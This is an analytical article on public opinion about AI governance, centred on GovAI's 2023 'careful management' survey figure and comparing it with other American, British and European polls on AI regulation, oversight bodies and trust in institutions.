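The 2023 post ends by leaving the practical question to AI developers, policymakers, academic researchers and civil society groups. Dreksler and colleagues recommended no particular rule, but they wrote of "management or regulation", although they had asked respondents only about management. They also assumed that some arrangement would satisfy everyone who agreed with the survey statement, which is doubtful because the statement was so broad.

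### Who has cited the figure

Few uses are documented, and most come from GovAI or the survey's own authors. The survey may also have been used in consultation responses, parliamentary papers or the press, but there is no basis for crediting it with influence on any law.

The clearest use of the survey outside GovAI is in AI Impacts' list of American polls. AI Impacts quotes the careful-management statement in full and gives only the American figures, including a fall in disagreement from 5% in 2018 to 3% in 2023. It also warns that these are partial results and "may not be representative", presumably because GovAI had chosen which question to publish first. The warning is fair, because a question that nearly everyone answers the same way is easy to turn into a headline.

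In their 2025 review, Dreksler and colleagues cite the survey as an example of research on whether AI should be "carefully managed" and list polls on regulation separately. Their findings on governance, which are mostly about regulation, oversight and trust, don't include the survey's 91% figure.

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), from the same month, is looser with the survey's wording. It says that polls show majority support for regulating AI, and it appears to cite the 2023 survey as one of them. If so, Dreksler and Baobao Zhang, who worked on both the survey and the paper, have described support for managing AI as support for regulating it. Other polls do support the claim, so the mismatch matters little, but a reader who followed that citation would find a question about managing AI.

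The phrase "careful management" also appears with no visible link to GovAI. *The tide is changing* (2023), a Responsible Technology Adoption Unit blog post about the British government's own tracking survey, used it to describe what people want for AI in sectors such as healthcare. Verian, which conducted the 2024 Eurobarometer, wrote that Europeans overwhelmingly support the "careful regulation" of AI, citing among other evidence the 84% who agreed that robots and AI need careful management.

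### The unpublished report

In July 2026, more than three years after the post appeared, GovAI's website still described the full report as upcoming. The authors had said they would release the questionnaire, its translations and their code with the report on the Open Science Framework, a site where researchers share materials, but there is no sign that they have. GovAI's staff page for the lead author, *Noemi Dreksler*, still featured the preliminary post in early 2026. In the post, the authors never explicitly promised to release the individual answers, which outsiders would need to recalculate the 91% or break it down.

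The unpublished results matter most to people who want to use the survey for policy. British officials can't find out how British respondents answered, and American campaigners can't tell whether Republicans and Democrats were equally likely to agree. The unpublished questions would also help more than the published one with the task the authors set, because they cover which governance problems people know about and which worry them most. For now, anyone who wants to know what kind of management people favour has to look at other polls.

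### Polls on specific policies

In 2023, several pollsters asked Americans about a government body for AI, which is one concrete form of management. The results below come from AI Impacts' list. The last column excludes people who gave no opinion.

| Pollster and month | Proposal | Support | Oppose | Support among those with a view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monmouth, January | Federal agency, like the FDA | 55% | 41% | 57% |
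| Public First, March | New agency for AI models, like the FDA | 50% | 23% | 68% |
| Data for Progress, March | Dedicated federal agency | 62% | 27% | 70% |
| Rethink Priorities, April | Federal agency, like the FDA | 70% | 21% | 77% |
| Ipsos, April | Dedicated oversight body | 69% | 18% | 79% |
| AI Policy Institute/YouGov, July | Federal agency | 56% | 14% | 80% |

Monmouth's poll is the most useful comparison because it was conducted in the month GovAI began interviewing. About nine in ten Americans in GovAI's survey agreed that AI needs careful management, but only 55% in Monmouth's poll wanted a federal agency to regulate it, and 41% were against.

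Support among people with a view rises down the table, which is consistent with growing demand for regulation during 2023, but the six pollsters worded their questions differently, so their results can't establish that demand grew. Monmouth and Rethink Priorities asked almost the same question three months apart, and their results differed by 15 percentage points. The difference in method could explain some of that gap, since Monmouth telephoned 805 people and Rethink Priorities surveyed 2,444 online. Opinion could also have changed after the release of GPT-4 and the open letter calling for a pause, which both appeared between the two polls.

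Ipsos asked 1,120 Americans about a longer list of measures in April 2023. It found that 81% supported guidelines requiring that people be told when they are dealing with an AI system, 77% supported making companies disclose information such as their data sources, and 74% supported licences or certificates for developers. Yet only 38% said government should have a major role in overseeing AI, while 49% preferred a minor one. People seem to like individual safeguards more than the large government role probably needed to enforce them all. In Public First's poll, only 24% thought banning new AI research was a good idea, while 48% thought it a bad one.

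The British government commissioned its own survey before it hosted the AI Safety Summit in November 2023. Deltapoll, which had also collected GovAI's European data, questioned people in nine countries for the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *International survey of public opinion on AI safety*. According to the 2025 review, 76% of people in Britain and 73% in the United States agreed that independent experts should test powerful AI to ensure it is safe, while only 6% and 7% disagreed. Fewer people supported an international safety institute backed by governments, with 62% in favour in Britain and 52% in the United States. Independent testing is a much more specific policy than careful management, and about three-quarters of the public still supported it, although people are also inclined to agree with a statement in favour of safety.

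### Who should manage AI

In *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) asked the same people both whether AI should be overseen and who should do it. They surveyed 2,000 American adults in March and April 2025 through a panel run by RAND, a research organisation. They first asked how important it was that someone monitor the most capable AI systems for safety and that "a responsible entity (such as the U.S. government or a non-profit organization)" oversee them. On a ten-point scale, 48% chose 10 and 78% chose 6 or higher. The wording has the same weakness as the careful-management statement, because few people would object to oversight by a body already described as responsible.

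They then asked whom people would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable systems. The most common answer was "none of the above". More than half of those who chose another option picked either a multinational partnership or a partnership between government and business. Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as having no opinion, which is generous, because it could just as well mean trusting nobody on the list. Operating AI is also different from regulating it, so someone might want a partnership to run advanced systems and Congress to write the rules.

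People who cared more about oversight did have somewhat different preferences. Sargent and colleagues used a multinomial logit model to estimate how the odds of picking each option over "none of the above" vary with a person's traits. Each extra point of importance given to oversight was associated with 23% higher odds of choosing a multinational partnership (a coefficient of 0.208), 12% higher odds of choosing the US government and 9% lower odds of choosing private firms. This suggests that demand for oversight goes with some distrust of industry, though the model can't show that one causes the other.

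In the seven-country experiment of December 2025, 14,239 respondents chose between pairs of hypothetical proposals, and their views were much weaker on who should govern AI than on what governance is for. According to *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, prioritizing safety over innovation raised a proposal's chance of being chosen by 12 points, while choosing government over companies raised it by only about 3. That gap is slightly misleading, because some pairs would have had the same authority in both proposals. If the features varied independently, government would have won about 53% of direct comparisons with companies, and safety about 62% of those with innovation.

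Americans, Britons and Germans all preferred government to companies to manage AI. Britons and Germans also favoured international over national regulation, but Americans had no clear preference. Across the seven countries, people preferred government authority over AI in policing and warfare but had no clear preference between government and companies for AI at work.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* reports a survey of 1,330 American adults from February and March 2026. When asked whether the government had done "too little", "too much" or "about the right amount" to regulate AI, 65% said "too little" and 8% said "too much". Unlike the careful-management statement, this question offers opposing answers and mentions regulation directly. Majorities of both Democrats (77%) and Republicans (53%) said "too little". The Center's release puts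 independents at 72%, but its later topline report puts them at 61%, possibly because the later table counts people who gave no party as independents.

Respondents were less sure who should act. When asked whether the federal government or the states should take the lead, 52% chose the federal government, 15% chose the states and 33% weren't sure.

The Center repeated the regulation question in June and July 2026, and 68% said "too little", up 2.5 points. The confidence interval for the change ran from −2.1 to +7.2, so opinion may not have changed. Over the same four months, though, the share opposing new data centres in their area rose by 12 points to 61%, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply*. Of the 1,320 people in the second survey, 1,241 had also taken part in the first, and the Center has published how their answers changed.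 No such analysis has yet been published for GovAI's returning respondents.

European polling is another reason not to treat the American and European publics as one, although GovAI's results for them were nearly identical. Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets* describes a survey by the pollster Mandate of nearly 14,000 people in nine countries. In that survey, 50% of Americans and 46% of Britons thought AI's effects on society were already negative, compared with 35% of people in continental Europe. GovAI's statement that AI requires careful management is too broad to show this kind of difference.

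### Trust in the people who would manage it

Americans want AI to be managed carefully but have low confidence in nearly every institution that might manage it. In the 2018 survey, 41% had a great deal or a fair amount of confidence in technology companies to manage AI in the public's best interests. The figure was 38% for research bodies run jointly by governments, such as the physics laboratory CERN, 28% for the United Nations and 27% for the federal government. GovAI (2019) reported that people put the most trust in the US military and universities when asked about building AI rather than managing it.

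*U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* found that a person's trust in these bodies did not predict whether they supported developing AI.

Figures for trust also depend heavily on how a pollster asks. In June 2023, 15% of Americans told Ipsos that they trusted AI companies to develop the technology responsibly, and 83% did not. A month later, Ipsos asked people whether they agreed with the statement that they trusted certain companies to keep their promises to develop AI responsibly, and 48% did. The British government's survey that October also found that 48% of Americans trusted technology companies to make their AI safe. The questions covered different companies and promises, but opinion is unlikely to have shifted by 33 points in a month. Some people probably agreed because the question gave them a statement to agree with.

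In May 2023, YouGov found that 66% of Britons had little or no confidence in technology companies to develop AI responsibly, and 69% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively.

Republicans now trust the American government to regulate AI more than Democrats do. IT-Online, a South African news site, reports an international survey in which 54% of Republicans trusted their government to regulate AI effectively, compared with 36% of Democrats. Democrats are also the most likely to say that the government has done too little. If the Annenberg figure of 77% holds for the same group, at least 41% of Democrats want more regulation but don't trust the government to do it well (77 + 64 − 100). The Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP*, based on a February 2026 survey, reports that Democrats used to be the more trusting party.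 The most likely explanation is that people were partly judging whichever administration was in office. If so, a low figure is weak evidence against having a federal regulator at all.

IT-Online reports a similar split in Europe, where supporters of populist parties were less likely than other people to trust the European Union to regulate AI, and supporters of right-leaning ones were more likely to trust the United States. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 Americans in October 2025 and found that trust in scientists to keep the public's interests in mind also differed by party, although AI itself was not a polarised issue.

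### Whether the polls amount to a mandate

Some researchers read these results as a mandate for regulation. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* concludes that current regulation is systematically out of line with what citizens want, and that the American approach, which favours innovation and the market, fits their preferences least. Sargent and colleagues argue that policymakers' main problem is now how to design institutions the public will accept, rather than whether to govern AI at all. Brookings' *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* argues that technologists and policymakers who ignore public opinion may fail to achieve their own goals.

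The more cautious reading is that polls can't settle which rules to adopt or who should write them. In their 2025 review, Dreksler and colleagues point out that surveys seldom tell people what a policy would cost or whether governments could carry out several at once. Someone who supports licences, testing and disclosure separately may not support all three after hearing that they would delay a useful medical product. A majority for "more" regulation also doesn't help lawmakers much when they have to choose between creating a new agency and giving an existing one wider powers.

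Both readings can be right because they concern different questions. The Annenberg results are good evidence that most Americans in 2026 wanted their government to do more about AI, and they don't depend on people's willingness to agree with a statement. The evidence on who should be in charge is much weaker. One study found a 3-point gap, "none of the above" came first in another, and one in three Annenberg respondents were unsure whether Washington or the states should lead. A member of Congress could fairly cite the 68% figure to argue for passing a law on AI, but not for any particular bill.
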